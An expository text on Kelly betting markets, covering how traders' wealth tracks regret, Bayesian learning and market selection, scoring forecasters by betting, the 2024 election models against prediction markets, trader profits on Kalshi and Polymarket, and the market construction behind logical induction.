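As the section on regret showed, a Kelly bettor who starts with a share w_i has w_i exp(L − L_i) after T bets, where L is the price's total log loss and L_i is the trader's. Call this later share W_i. In the ratio of two traders' shares, the price's loss cancels:

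ln(W_i/W_j) = L_j − L_i + ln(w_i/w_j)

Now let R_i be trader i's regret, which is L_i minus the total loss of the best fixed forecast in hindsight. Both traders have the same benchmark, so L_j − L_i equals R_j − R_i, and

ln(W_i/W_j) = R_j − R_i + ln(w_i/w_j)

The equation holds for any number of bets and any outcomes. Any other shared benchmark would also cancel, but this one lets us use regret bounds that computer scientists have already proved.

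A trader survives if their wealth share stays above some positive level forever, and vanishes if it tends to zero. According to the equation, a trader survives only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a constant. This is much stricter than the usual standard for a "no-regret" learner, that regret per bet tends to zero. Suppose one trader's regret grows like ln T and another's like 2 ln T. Both meet the usual standard, but the second trader's wealth relative to the first's falls like 1/T, reaching a thousandth of its starting value after 1,000 bets.

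### Small errors that never stop adding up

Even a trader who knows the true probability has some regret, because the best fixed forecast in hindsight is the observed frequency, which differs from the true probability by chance. This regret averages about half a nat for a yes-or-no event and (S − 1)/2 nats for S outcomes, however many bets there are.

A Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses does almost as well as someone who knows the truth, provided the truth is on the list. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the trader starts with equal weights on 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The market's regret bound also applies to a single Bayesian, so this trader's log wealth is never more than ln 3, or 1.10 nats, behind that of someone who knows the truth.

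Another trader starts by treating all probabilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This trader forecasts like the earlier market with a trader for every belief, whose regret grew like ½ ln T. The forecast converges to the true probability, and after t bets the average loss on the next bet is about 1/(2t) nats, but the sum of these shrinking losses grows without limit.

The table compares this trader with one who knows that the probability is 0.7. Both start with the same wealth.

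| Bets | Typical forecast error, in percentage points | Average gap in log wealth | Equivalent fraction of the informed trader's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.046 | 6.3 | 0.19% |

The trader's wealth also shrinks toward zero relative to that of the Bayesian with three hypotheses, but slowly. Each further tenfold drop in relative wealth takes a hundred times as many bets.

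### The price of an extra parameter

A trader who has to estimate d unknown numbers loses about d/(2t) nats on each bet, which adds up to (d/2) ln T. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley give the fuller formula from statistics. For independent outcomes and a smooth prior that covers the truth, the trader's total log loss exceeds that of someone who knows the truth by about

(d/2) ln(T/2π) + ½ ln det I(θ) − ln g(θ)

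apart from a random term that doesn't grow. Here θ stands for the true parameter values and g(θ) is the prior density there. I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the outcomes distinguish nearby parameter values. Only the first term grows with T, so a better prior can't make up for an extra parameter in the long run.

This explains the result in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) that, among Bayesians whose priors include the truth, markets favour those with the smaller parameter space. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to a different theorem in that paper, a general condition for traders to vanish. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) illustrates the penalty for extra parameters with two Bayesians who bet on independent tosses of a coin. One estimates a single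 probability of heads. The other allows the probability to depend on the previous toss, and so estimates two. Both learn the truth, but the second uses some of the evidence to learn that the previous toss is irrelevant. That trader falls behind by about ½ ln T nats after T tosses, or roughly 4.6 nats after 10,000, and eventually vanishes.

The simpler model wins only because it is right. If each toss had a 70% chance of repeating the last one, the first trader would end up forecasting 0.5 every time and lose 0.082 nats per toss compared with someone who knew the pattern. Over 10,000 tosses, the loss would exceed 800 nats, so a trader with the extra parameter would do much better.

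A trader loses far less wealth by adding one more hypothesis to a finite list than by adding a parameter. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* includes a simulation in which the true probability is 0.7, one Bayesian considers 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and another also considers 0.5. Each starts by giving equal weight to every value on their list. Both survive, and the early bets determine how they divide the money. In the long run, only the initial weight each gave to 0.7 matters. The ratio of their wealth tends to ⅓ divided by ¼, so the first trader's share approaches 57% and the second's 43%.

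### Bayesians with the wrong list

If a Bayesian trader's list of models doesn't include the truth, the trader's regret grows in proportion to T (see the section on regret). The trader's share of wealth therefore goes to zero against any no-regret learner, however small the error.

A second simulation in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* ran for a million rounds, again with a true probability of 0.7. A Bayesian with the hypotheses 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 traded against a UCB learner with the hypotheses 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. UCB is an algorithm that bets on one hypothesis at a time, choosing the one with the best record after adding a bonus for those it has tried less often. During the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian still held half the wealth about half of the time. But in the second half of the run, the UCB learner had almost all the wealth almost all the time.

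In this simulation, only the UCB learner considered the correct hypothesis, so the result doesn't show that UCB is the better way to learn. When both traders considered 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the Bayesian drove the UCB learner out of the market. UCB keeps returning to inferior hypotheses to check them, so its regret keeps growing.

But some no-regret learners don't need the right answer in advance. A trader who starts with all probabilities equally likely will eventually beat any Bayesian whose list of candidates omits the true probability, but this can take a long time. Suppose a coin is fair and a trader always forecasts a 51% chance of heads. The error reduces the trader's log wealth by only 0.0002 nats per toss. A rival who starts with all probabilities equally likely loses more than that at first, and catches up in average log wealth only after about 21,000 tosses. After 200,000 tosses, the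 trader who says 51% is about 35 nats behind and has almost nothing left.

If a trader's forecast is off by ε, the time until a rival overtakes grows, as ε shrinks, at most like 1/ε² when the rival's regret is constant and like 1/ε⁴ when it grows like √T. For a rival with regret of order ln T, *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* gives an upper bound of order 1/ε³, but solving the equation directly gives ln(1/ε)/ε², which is shorter for small errors. These times depend on the rival's actual regret. The known guarantees for learning algorithms are mostly worst-case bounds, so an algorithm with a worse guarantee need not do worse in practice. In the simulations, when a UCB learner with three hypotheses competed against one with four, the two were about equally rich in the long run.

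### Errors in updating

A Bayesian can have the right hypothesis and still fail to settle on it. Suppose a trader who compares two hypotheses makes a 1% error at every update. Half the time, at random, the trader multiplies the old log odds by 0.99 and the new evidence by 1.01. The rest of the time, the trader swaps the two factors. On average, both the old log odds and the new evidence get the correct weight.

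These errors don't cancel, because 0.99 × 1.01 is 0.9999. Each pair of opposite errors slightly reduces the weight of old evidence, which typically halves after about 14,000 updates. The odds in favour of the truth therefore stop growing and keep fluctuating. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* proves that regret then grows in proportion to T, and concludes that the trader vanishes against any rival who converges to the truth.

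In practice such small errors would hardly matter. If the hypotheses are 0.7 and 0.8 and the first is right, each outcome adds an average of 0.028 to the log odds in its favour. With thousands of outcomes still in memory, the odds in favour of the truth are usually enormous, and the average loss per bet is tiny. Errors of 10% are more serious because they halve the weight of old evidence after about 140 updates, so a run of misleading outcomes can change the trader's mind.

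### Insurance against a wrong prior

The regularised update in the last section helps a Bayesian when the truth moves from one listed hypothesis to another, but not when it is missing from the list. For that case, *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* proposes a trader who starts as a Bayesian and runs a no-regret algorithm on the side without betting on it. The trader keeps track of how far the Bayesian forecasts have fallen behind in total log loss, and switches permanently to the other algorithm if the gap after t bets reaches

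B √(2t ln(π²t² / (6δρ)))

Here B is the largest possible loss on one bet, ρ is the smallest prior weight and δ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. The threshold has to be high because a Bayesian with a correct prior can fall behind for a while through bad luck. No rival can expect to gain on the Bayesian under the Bayesian's own mixture forecast, so a very large gap is unlikely unless the prior is wrong.

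With δ = 1/T, a trader whose prior contains the truth switches with probability at most 1/T, and being able to switch adds at most B to expected regret. If the prior is wrong, the trader's regret exceeds the no-regret algorithm's by at most B plus the threshold after T bets. This excess grows slightly faster than √T, so regret per bet still tends to zero.

But this gives little protection, as the identity between wealth and regret shows. Take the Bayesian with hypotheses 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 and equal prior weights, and suppose no forecast may go below 0.1. Over a million bets with a true probability of 0.7, the trader would typically switch only after about 560,000 bets, when it is already nearly 16,000 nats behind. The gap stays constant from then on, so the trader meets the definition of survival if betting continues forever, but its share of wealth is too small to matter.

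The trader can do better by giving half the starting money to the Bayesian strategy and half to the no-regret algorithm, and never moving any between them. Whatever the outcomes, total wealth is then at least half of what the better strategy alone would have produced, so the trader's regret exceeds the lower of the two strategies' regrets by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Since ln 2 is never more than B, this guarantee is at least as strong as the switching rule's when the prior is right and far stronger when it is wrong.

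### Copying the most successful trader

Traders can also learn from each other's results. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, considers a trader who always copies the beliefs of whoever has done best so far. If two other traders are equally accurate and keep overtaking each other, the copier is ruined, even with no transaction costs.

Suppose a coin is fair, but one trader believes the probability of heads is 0.6 and another believes it is 0.4. A third trader, the copier, bets with whichever of the two is wealthier and switches only after the other has moved ahead. The copier is therefore still betting with the old leader on the toss that puts the new one in front, so each change of leader cuts the copier's wealth relative to the leader's by a third. In 10,000 tosses the lead changes about 40 times on average, which lowers the logarithm of the copier's relative wealth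 by about 16 nats. In an endless series of tosses, the lead keeps changing and these losses continue.

Neither of the other two traders stays ahead of the copier permanently, because each falls far behind whenever the other has a long lucky run. So comparing the copier with one rival at a time may not show that the copier is ruined. Massari instead compares each trader with a Bayesian mixture of all the traders. When everyone is equally patient, a trader vanishes if and only if their forecasts are less accurate than the mixture's in the long run. In a Kelly market, the mixture is the price, and this condition follows from the formula w_i exp(L − L_i).

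Copying the price is safer because, with log utility, a trader who adopts the price as a belief never bets and never falls behind the market. If all traders have relative risk aversion γ above 1, and the lead among the others keeps changing, the trader who copies the price ends up with all the wealth. This happens because disagreement among cautious traders makes the market's forecasts better than their own, as in Massari's alternating sequence.

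### When a little learning makes prices worse

Prices do not necessarily improve when every trader in a market learns from more data. Giachini, Mousavi and Ottaviani (2024), in *From zero-intelligence to Bayesian learning*, simulated Kelly bettors who each have two wrong hypotheses, one too low and one too high, chosen at random. Each trader starts by weighting the two equally, then applies Bayes' rule to only the last n outcomes. A trader with n = 0 always forecasts the midpoint, while one with unlimited memory is an ordinary Bayesian and settles on the hypothesis closer to the truth.

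The researchers measured accuracy by the average relative entropy of the price from the true probability. For a true probability of 0.5, they averaged over 250 runs of 10,000 bets in markets of 50, 100 or 150 traders. Prices were least accurate when traders remembered about ten outcomes and most accurate when they had no memory or an unlimited one, with no significant difference between those two. Accuracy was lowest at about five remembered outcomes when the true probability was 0.8, and at between ten and twenty when it was 0.2. Accuracy also fell and then rose with memory at 0.05, but more memory mostly helped at 0.95, where one of a trader's hypotheses is bound to be close to the truth.

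If the true probability of success is 0.5 and a trader's hypotheses are 0.3 and 0.7, the trader's forecast is exactly right without a memory. With a memory, the trader reacts to chance. Remembering one outcome moves the forecast to 0.58 after each success and 0.42 after each failure. Remembering ten outcomes moves it up to 0.69 when seven of them are successes.

In the long run the price is as accurate as the best trader, whose accuracy depends on how the traders learn. Without memory, the price is accurate only if some trader's two hypotheses average out close to the truth. With unlimited memory, a single accurate hypothesis is enough, and 100 traders have 200 hypotheses between them. With a short memory, both of a trader's hypotheses need to be accurate, which is much rarer. In very large markets some trader meets even this condition, so the differences in price accuracy disappear.

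Traders without memory do well partly because of the experiment's design. Each trader's two hypotheses always lie on opposite sides of the truth, so averaging them cancels some of the error. If both could be too high, a trader who never learned would not have this advantage.

### Lucky traders in very large markets

Massari's 2019 paper describes a market in which traders who know the true probabilities lose everything to traders who never learn. An urn contains one red and one white ball. In each round, someone draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The informed traders see what is in the urn before every draw. Each of the other traders always assigns the same probability to red, and there is one such trader for every probability between 0 and 1. As in the economy from the section on slower learning, all traders plan ahead and share the same patience and risk aversion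 γ.

The proportion of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Each member of the crowd is therefore almost certain to be wrong, yet one of them will have the right belief by luck.

With log utility, neither group gains wealth relative to the other if the crowd's starting wealth is spread evenly over the beliefs. After k red balls in n draws, the crowd's wealth-weighted average belief is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which equals the proportion of red in the urn. The traders in the crowd don't learn, but money moves between them in a way that makes the market's forecast the same as that of someone who can see the urn.

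With other values of γ, a trader's consumption is proportional to the probability they gave to the whole history, raised to the power 1/γ. If γ = ½, this probability is squared. The informed traders' probability for the history equals the crowd's average, and the average of the crowd's squared probabilities is larger than the square of that average, so the crowd consumes more. Suppose the two groups start with equal consumption and about half the balls drawn are red. After 10,000 draws, the informed traders consume only about 1.8% as much as the crowd, and their share tends to zero. If γ is above 1, the inequality reverses and the crowd's share tends to zero instead.

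Prices become accurate either way. When the crowd wins, the money ends up with traders whose beliefs match the observed frequency of red. By then the urn contains so many balls that adding one hardly changes the proportion, so the lucky belief is almost correct for the next draw.

Luck can help a trader here because the crowd's beliefs cover every possibility. In their survey, Blume and Easley reject a broader claim that the economists DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann made in 1991, that poorly informed traders can thrive as a group because a few of them get lucky. If a fixed number of traders share the same wrong belief, each one's wealth share tends to zero, and so does the group's. The 1991 claim seems to hold only if the number of traders goes to infinity before time does.

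Massari's result also weakens when the crowd is finite. If the crowd has 1,000 traders, one of whom is sure to be right, and γ = ½, the informed traders survive but end up consuming about a thousandth as much as the crowd.

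## What happens when real forecasts are made to bet against each other?

Because the wealth of Kelly bettors follows Bayes' rule, researchers can compare forecasters by letting them bet against each other. This is most useful for forecasts that change before the outcome is known, such as a team's chance of winning a game in progress. The usual method averages the log loss or Brier score of all the forecasts, which ignores the order in which they came. Michael Beuoy's *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* instead treats each model as a Kelly bettor that trades again whenever a forecast changes.

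### Trading again before the result

Suppose trader i's existing contracts will leave the trader with a_i if the event happens and b_i if it does not. At price m, these holdings are worth

c_i = m a_i + (1 − m) b_i

This is their marked-to-market value. A Kelly bettor treats it as cash and splits it according to belief, which gives c_i p_i/m if the event happens and c_i (1 − p_i)/(1 − m) if it does not. The price is again an average belief, m = Σ c_i p_i, but the weights c_i now depend on the price. Solving the two equations together gives

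m = Σ p_i b_i / (1 − Σ p_i (a_i − b_i))

The values c_i add up to 1, and Beuoy reads them as credibilities, meaning each model's current probability of being the correct one.

In his example, Bob and Alice each start with 50 dollars and forecast a basketball game at the start of every quarter.

| Quarter | Bob's forecast of a home win | Alice's forecast | Price | Value of Bob's holdings | Bob's wealth if the home team wins | Bob's wealth if it loses |
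|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.65 | $50.00 | $61.54 | $28.57 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | $45.05 | $45.05 | $45.05 |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 0.665 | $45.05 | $33.88 | $67.21 |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | $40.55 | $40.55 | $40.55 |

Bob bets on the home team at 65 cents and closes the bet at 50. He then bets against it at 66 cents and closes that bet at 80. He closes each bet when he and the other forecaster agree on the probability, because two Kelly bettors who agree don't want an open bet with each other. Both bets are closed at a loss before the game is decided, so Bob's credibility falls from 50% to 41% whoever wins. The two forecasters still have the same average log loss and average Brier score, because each said 80% twice and 50% twice.

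Credibilities follow Bayes' rule less closely before the game ends. Bob's 45% at the start of the second quarter is an average of the credibility he would have after a home win, 61.5%, and after a home loss, 28.6%, weighted by the current price. A Bayesian would instead use the probability each model had given to the events of the first quarter. Forecasters rarely publish those probabilities, so the price of the final result is used instead. If both models are wrong about the game, the credibilities will be wrong too.

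In *Dynamic Probability Scoring Rules, Statistical Martingale Testing and Model Selection*, Vecer had already proposed trading two changing forecasts against each other. He showed that a trader who uses the true probabilities makes an expected profit against a trader who uses any other series of forecasts, whatever utility function sets the size of the trades. Kelly betting is needed only to interpret the resulting wealth as a posterior probability.

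### Simulated games

Beuoy tested the method on a game like volleyball, in which a team needs 100 points and a two-point lead to win. One model knew team A's true chance of winning each point and the other did not. The table shows how often each method gave the correct model the better score, over 10,000 simulated games per row.

| A's true chance per point | What the incorrect model assumes | Kelly wealth | Average log loss | Average Brier score |
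|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| 53% | 50% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| 50% | 50%, adjusted slightly towards A's record in the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| 50% | A number that drifts at random between 40% and 60% | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

In the second row, the average scores beat Kelly betting simply because A wins about 80% of the games, compared with half in the first row. A model that assumes 53% gives A a better chance of winning the game at every score than a model that assumes 50%, so it has the lower average loss whenever A wins. Which model has the lower average loss therefore depends only on who won.

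If the two models are equally likely to be correct, Kelly wealth identifies the correct one 65.7% of the time and the average does so 65.2% of the time. Applying Bayes' rule directly to the final score would succeed about 66% of the time, and no method that uses only the points can do better. A single game contains too little evidence to separate such similar models.

Kelly betting has a clear advantage in the last two rows, where the incorrect model reacts to noise. A trader who follows such a model keeps buying after a lucky run and selling when the run ends, losing money on each reversal.

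The other advantage appears over a series of games, when each model carries its wealth from one game to the next. Beuoy compared 110 pairs of models with different point probabilities between 45% and 55%. After one game, Kelly wealth was more accurate for 50 pairs and the average scores for 46. After five games the counts were 98 and 11. After 50 games they were 61 and 2, with the other 47 tied. All these contests include a correct model, so they don't show how well the method ranks models that are all wrong.

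### Wealth as a test statistic

Beuoy's models set the price between them. A forecaster can also bet against a price that somebody else sets. After a series of settled bets, a Kelly bettor who began with 1 dollar has

(probability the bettor gave to all the outcomes) / (probability the prices gave to them)

This is a likelihood ratio. If the prices are the true probabilities, the expected multiple on each bet is

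m × p/m + (1 − m) × (1 − p)/(1 − m) = 1

so the bettor gains nothing on average. Suppose the bettor plans to stop on reaching 20 dollars. Expected wealth at that point still can't exceed 1 dollar, so the chance of ever getting there is at most one in 20. A bettor who does reach 20 dollars has therefore found evidence against the prices at the 5% level.

Statisticians call this testing by betting, and the bettor's wealth is an e-value. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes researchers who start with 1 dollar and bet against the hypothesis that a treatment has no effect as patients enrol. They reject the hypothesis if they reach 40 dollars, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 2.5% however often they check. With an ordinary p-value, checking repeatedly until the result looks good increases that risk.

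The protection makes it harder to reject a forecast. If a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, an ordinary one-sided test rejects fairness at the 5% level, because a fair coin gives 60 or more heads only 2.8% of the time. But betting at even odds with a forecast of 60% heads, the best fixed forecast in hindsight, turns $1 into only about $7.50.

The bettor doesn't have to know the right forecast in advance. *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies* (2026) describes bettors who estimate the Kelly stake from the data so far, including one who uses Krichevsky and Trofimov's method. If the hypothesis allows several distributions, as "no effect" does when the recovery rate is unknown, the tester plays a separate game against each one and reports the lowest wealth, as *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance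 testing and p-hacking* (2026) recommends betting partly because it makes it obvious that the tester must announce the bet beforehand and that a large win may still be luck.

### Election models against the market

*Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021) proposed giving a virtual trader a budget and having it trade with an election model's forecasts as its beliefs. In *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) did this for the November 2024 US elections. Their virtual traders used the models of FiveThirtyEight, *The Economist* and Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin, and traded at Polymarket's prices from early August to election day. The contracts covered the presidency, the popular vote, 15 states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races.

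No model beat the market in the presidential race, but some beat it convincingly in less visible races. Profits depended on how much risk the traders accepted, but the ranking of the models stayed the same over a wide range of risk levels.

Sethi and colleagues chose profit as the measure because a flaw in a model can improve its average Brier score. Crane and Strumpf (2026) describe an example from Silver's model in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. After the Democratic convention, the model marked down Kamala Harris's polls to allow for a temporary boost that never came. Donald Trump's chances in the model rose for two weeks and then fell back. Because Trump won, this temporary rise improved the model's average score, but a trader who followed it would have tended to buy high and sell low.

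Crane and Strumpf ran a simpler test on Kalshi's prices from the last month of the campaign. Each day, a trader who believed a model bought one contract on whichever side was underpriced according to that model. The table shows the profit or loss in cents per dollar staked, before fees.

| Model | Presidency | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
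| Silver Bulletin | −92 | – | – | – |
| *The Economist* | −100 | −50 | −7 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | −92 | −83 | +5 | +58 |

The losses on the presidency are not decisive, because they come from a single event. *The Economist*'s model gave Trump a lower chance each day than Kalshi did, so its trader bet on Harris every time and lost everything when Trump won. Repeating the bet for a month provided almost no more evidence than making it once.

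A Kelly bet better measures how much evidence the result provides. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5% over that month, while the models averaged 50% to 51%. A trader using a model's forecast would have lost about 15% of their wealth on one Kelly bet at those averages. Trump's victory therefore favours the market over the models by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

Andrew Gelman (2025), who helped build *The Economist*'s model, makes a similar point about the work of Sethi and colleagues in a blog post on *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*. He calls the election "a sample of size 1", despite the long series of daily forecasts, and thinks that changing one modelling choice would have improved his team's result. He adds that traders read the forecasts, and that the same polls influence both the traders and the forecasts.

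The House and Senate races add more outcomes, but national swings affect many of them at once. Both papers found that models did best where markets drew little attention. In Crane and Strumpf's data, however, the House district markets were open for only six days and attracted $236,000 in total. Crane and Strumpf consider this sample too small to rule out the possibility that the market had a bad week.

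### Prices and beliefs in the laboratory

We can't tell from elections whether a price equals the traders' average belief, because nobody knows what each trader believed. Mantovani and Filippin (2026), in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, created markets where they did know. They divided 440 people into groups of 11. In each trading period, a computer chose an urn with 47, 49, 51 or 53 blue marbles out of 100, and a contract paid 100 units if most of the marbles were blue. Each trader received a different private clue, a number within five of the true count. If everyone applies Bayes' rule to their clue, the average probability they give to a blue majority is 29%, 41%, 59% or 71%, depending on the urn.

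Half of the groups traded in a call auction, where people submit orders without seeing anyone else's and all trades take place at one price. The other half used a double auction, where they could watch bids and trades for three minutes. The researchers expected call auction prices to be closer to the average belief, because people who can't see the price are more likely to act on their own information, as the pricing theorem requires.

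The results were the opposite, with closing prices in the double auction not differing significantly from the average belief and call auction prices staying too close to 50. In the call auction, people switched from buying to selling at a price closer to 50 than their stated belief, as if they knew less than they did. Fractional Kelly betting can't explain this, since a fractional Kelly bettor still buys whenever the price is below their belief.

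Risk aversion had less effect than the theory predicts. Mantovani and Filippin grouped people by how cautiously they had invested in an earlier task. Average relative risk aversion γ was 0.23 in the bolder groups and 1.41 in the more cautious ones; log utility corresponds to γ = 1. For the urn with 47 blue marbles, the theory predicts prices of about 40 and 25 for the two types of group. The actual difference was only two to four units, and prices were no closer to the average belief in groups whose γ was near 1. The experiment could reliably detect only large effects, but the predicted effect was large.

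The traders also changed their beliefs, mostly for the worse. Those whose clues ruled out a blue majority gave it a probability of about 4% before trading, but 13% after the double auction and 16% after the call auction. People's beliefs moved towards the price rather than the truth. The theorem requires traders to ignore the price, and fully rational traders would interpret it correctly, but these traders did neither.

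### Who makes money on Kalshi and Polymarket?

On real exchanges, a small group of traders has most of the influence. Crane and Strumpf found that 0.2% of the users in Kalshi's 2024 election markets made more than 5,000 trades each and accounted for 79% of the volume. As a group they earned 1.5% on the money they traded, after fees, while people who traded only once lost 56%. Crane and Strumpf write that prediction markets "are not averaging mechanisms", yet their model sets the price equal to the average belief, weighted by dollars. The two views are compatible if accurate traders put up most of the dollars.

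A Kelly market would reach that state by moving money to accurate traders as bet after bet settles. Kalshi's election markets can't have reached it this way, because they opened in October 2024 and had settled almost nothing before election day. The heavy traders must have brought their money from elsewhere, including Kalshi's other markets.

PredictIt limits such influence by letting each trader put at most $850 into a contract. Its price for Trump averaged 53% in the last month of the 2024 campaign, compared with 57% to 60% on markets without a cap. The cap may explain the difference, but this is again evidence from one election.

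*Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the top 1% of Polymarket accounts provide 79.2% of the money at stake, and warns that people who stake more are not necessarily better informed. Researchers from London Business School and Yale tried to separate skill from luck among 1.7 million accounts. One of them writes in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts profit persistently, and that their trades bring most of the new information into prices. But ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that the researchers judged only 12% of the most profitable accounts to be skilled. In the short run, wealth is a noisy measure of accuracy, as Bayes' rule also implies when there are few independent outcomes.

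Some traders make money without forecasting well. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* quotes Joshua Della Vedova's findings from 222 million trades. Ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but lost money, while automated traders picked it about half the time and earned $133 million. One reason is that traders can pay too much for the winning side. Someone who pays 95 cents for a $1 contract that pays out 94% of the time is nearly always right but loses an average of one cent per contract.

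The other reason is that real markets don't have a single price. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that successful traders post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept existing offers. A trader who buys at 48 cents and sells at 52 makes money without any opinion about the event. That trader's share of wealth rises, but this isn't evidence that anyone's beliefs are correct.

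Fees also change who trades. In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan (2023) added fees to a market of log-utility traders whose beliefs are right on average. With a fee of 1 cent per contract, traders whose beliefs are within a cent of the price stay out, and they are the ones with the most accurate beliefs. The price usually remains close to the average belief. At the time, Kalshi charged 7% of m(1 − m), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. Apart from rounding, this fee is never more than 7% of the price, so fees explain little of the 60% loss that Bürgi and colleagues found on contracts under 10 cents.

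If buyers of those contracts could bet only their original money, such losses would soon leave them with little influence on prices. On a real exchange, newcomers can replace them. Daily purchases in Kalshi's election markets grew from $0.3 million on 4 October 2024 to $114 million on election day, and 63% of all the buying took place in the last five days. New deposits can therefore affect prices far more than past winnings do.

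Researchers can't measure traders' wealth shares directly either. Kelly's rule applies to a bettor's total wealth, but an exchange's records show only the money and bets on that exchange. On Polymarket, the records may not even identify the bettor, because one person can use several accounts and several people can share one, as *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) cautions.

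## What does logical induction take from betting markets?

Logical induction uses a market to give probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, whereas the markets discussed so far price events in the world, such as elections and coin tosses. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed the method in *Logical Induction* (2016). They describe it as an extension of the work of Beygelzimer and colleagues to every sentence of a formal language. They kept the idea that prices are beliefs but replaced the Kelly bettors with arbitrary trading programs, so wealth in their market need not follow Bayes' rule.

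### Doubt about the consequences of what we know

Someone who knows the definition of π may still not know whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. They can settle this by calculating, but not by observing the world. Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for such doubt, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, because Bayesian theory assumes that people have already worked out every consequence of what they know.

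The usual argument for the probability rules has the same weakness. Anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall, known as a Dutch book. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also win for certain against someone who gives a 7 the wrong odds. A person would have to know every mathematical truth to be safe from every Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that their prices be safe from strategies that a computer can work out reasonably fast.

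### The logical induction criterion

The market needs a source of proofs, such as a program that, by day n, has listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. For every claim, the market posts a daily price for a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true. The traders are programs whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³ steps. Their orders may depend on the day's prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

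Some contracts never pay out, because the axioms neither prove nor refute the claim. The definition therefore values a trader's holdings in every "plausible world". A plausible world is any way of marking claims true or false that agrees with the theorems listed so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

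Suppose a contract on a claim φ always costs 50 cents and a contract on "not not φ" always costs 60. Each day, a trader can buy a tenth of a contract on φ and sell a tenth of a contract on "not not φ", making one cent. The two claims are both true or both false in every plausible world, so the contracts cancel out and the trader risks nothing. The trader can do this without knowing whether φ is true or what it means. The trader's gains have no limit, so these prices fail the criterion.

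Garrabrant and colleagues give another example, in which the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ, so contracts on the two sentences never pay out. A trader buys ten contracts on φ at 20 cents and ten on ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. Once the program lists "φ or ψ", the contracts are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world. If the trader can keep buying at those prices, it exploits the market.

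The lower limit on net worth excludes traders who win only by taking ever larger risks. A trader might buy 10 contracts and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100, then with 1,000. It profits every time, but the amount it could lose keeps growing, so this doesn't count as exploitation.

### Building prices that no trader can exploit

The construction starts with a list of all efficient traders. No general method can tell which programs always finish in time, so the list pairs every program with every possible time limit. A program that doesn't produce a valid order within its limit makes no trade that day. Trader k joins on day k, so each day's list is finite.

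The next step caps losses by giving each trader copies with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on. A copy places the trader's orders but scales them down if they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world. If a copy has 3 dollars left in one such world and the next order would lose 6 dollars there, it places at most half the order. Any trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly like the original.

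A single "trading firm" then adds up the orders of all the copies, multiplying those of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The most the firm can lose is

Σ_k Σ_b b × 2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars

If any copy's gains are unlimited, so are the firm's, because the other copies together can lose at most 2 dollars. It is therefore enough to find prices the firm can't exploit.

The firm's orders depend on the prices, so the market has to account for those orders when it sets the prices. Consider a rule that raises each price by the number of contracts the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. The rule is continuous because the traders' orders vary continuously with the prices. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't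 trade a claim, buys it for a dollar or sells it for nothing, so it can't make a profit in any world.

These exact prices may not be fractions that a computer can write down, so the algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The firm's gains over all days then total at most 1 dollar, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

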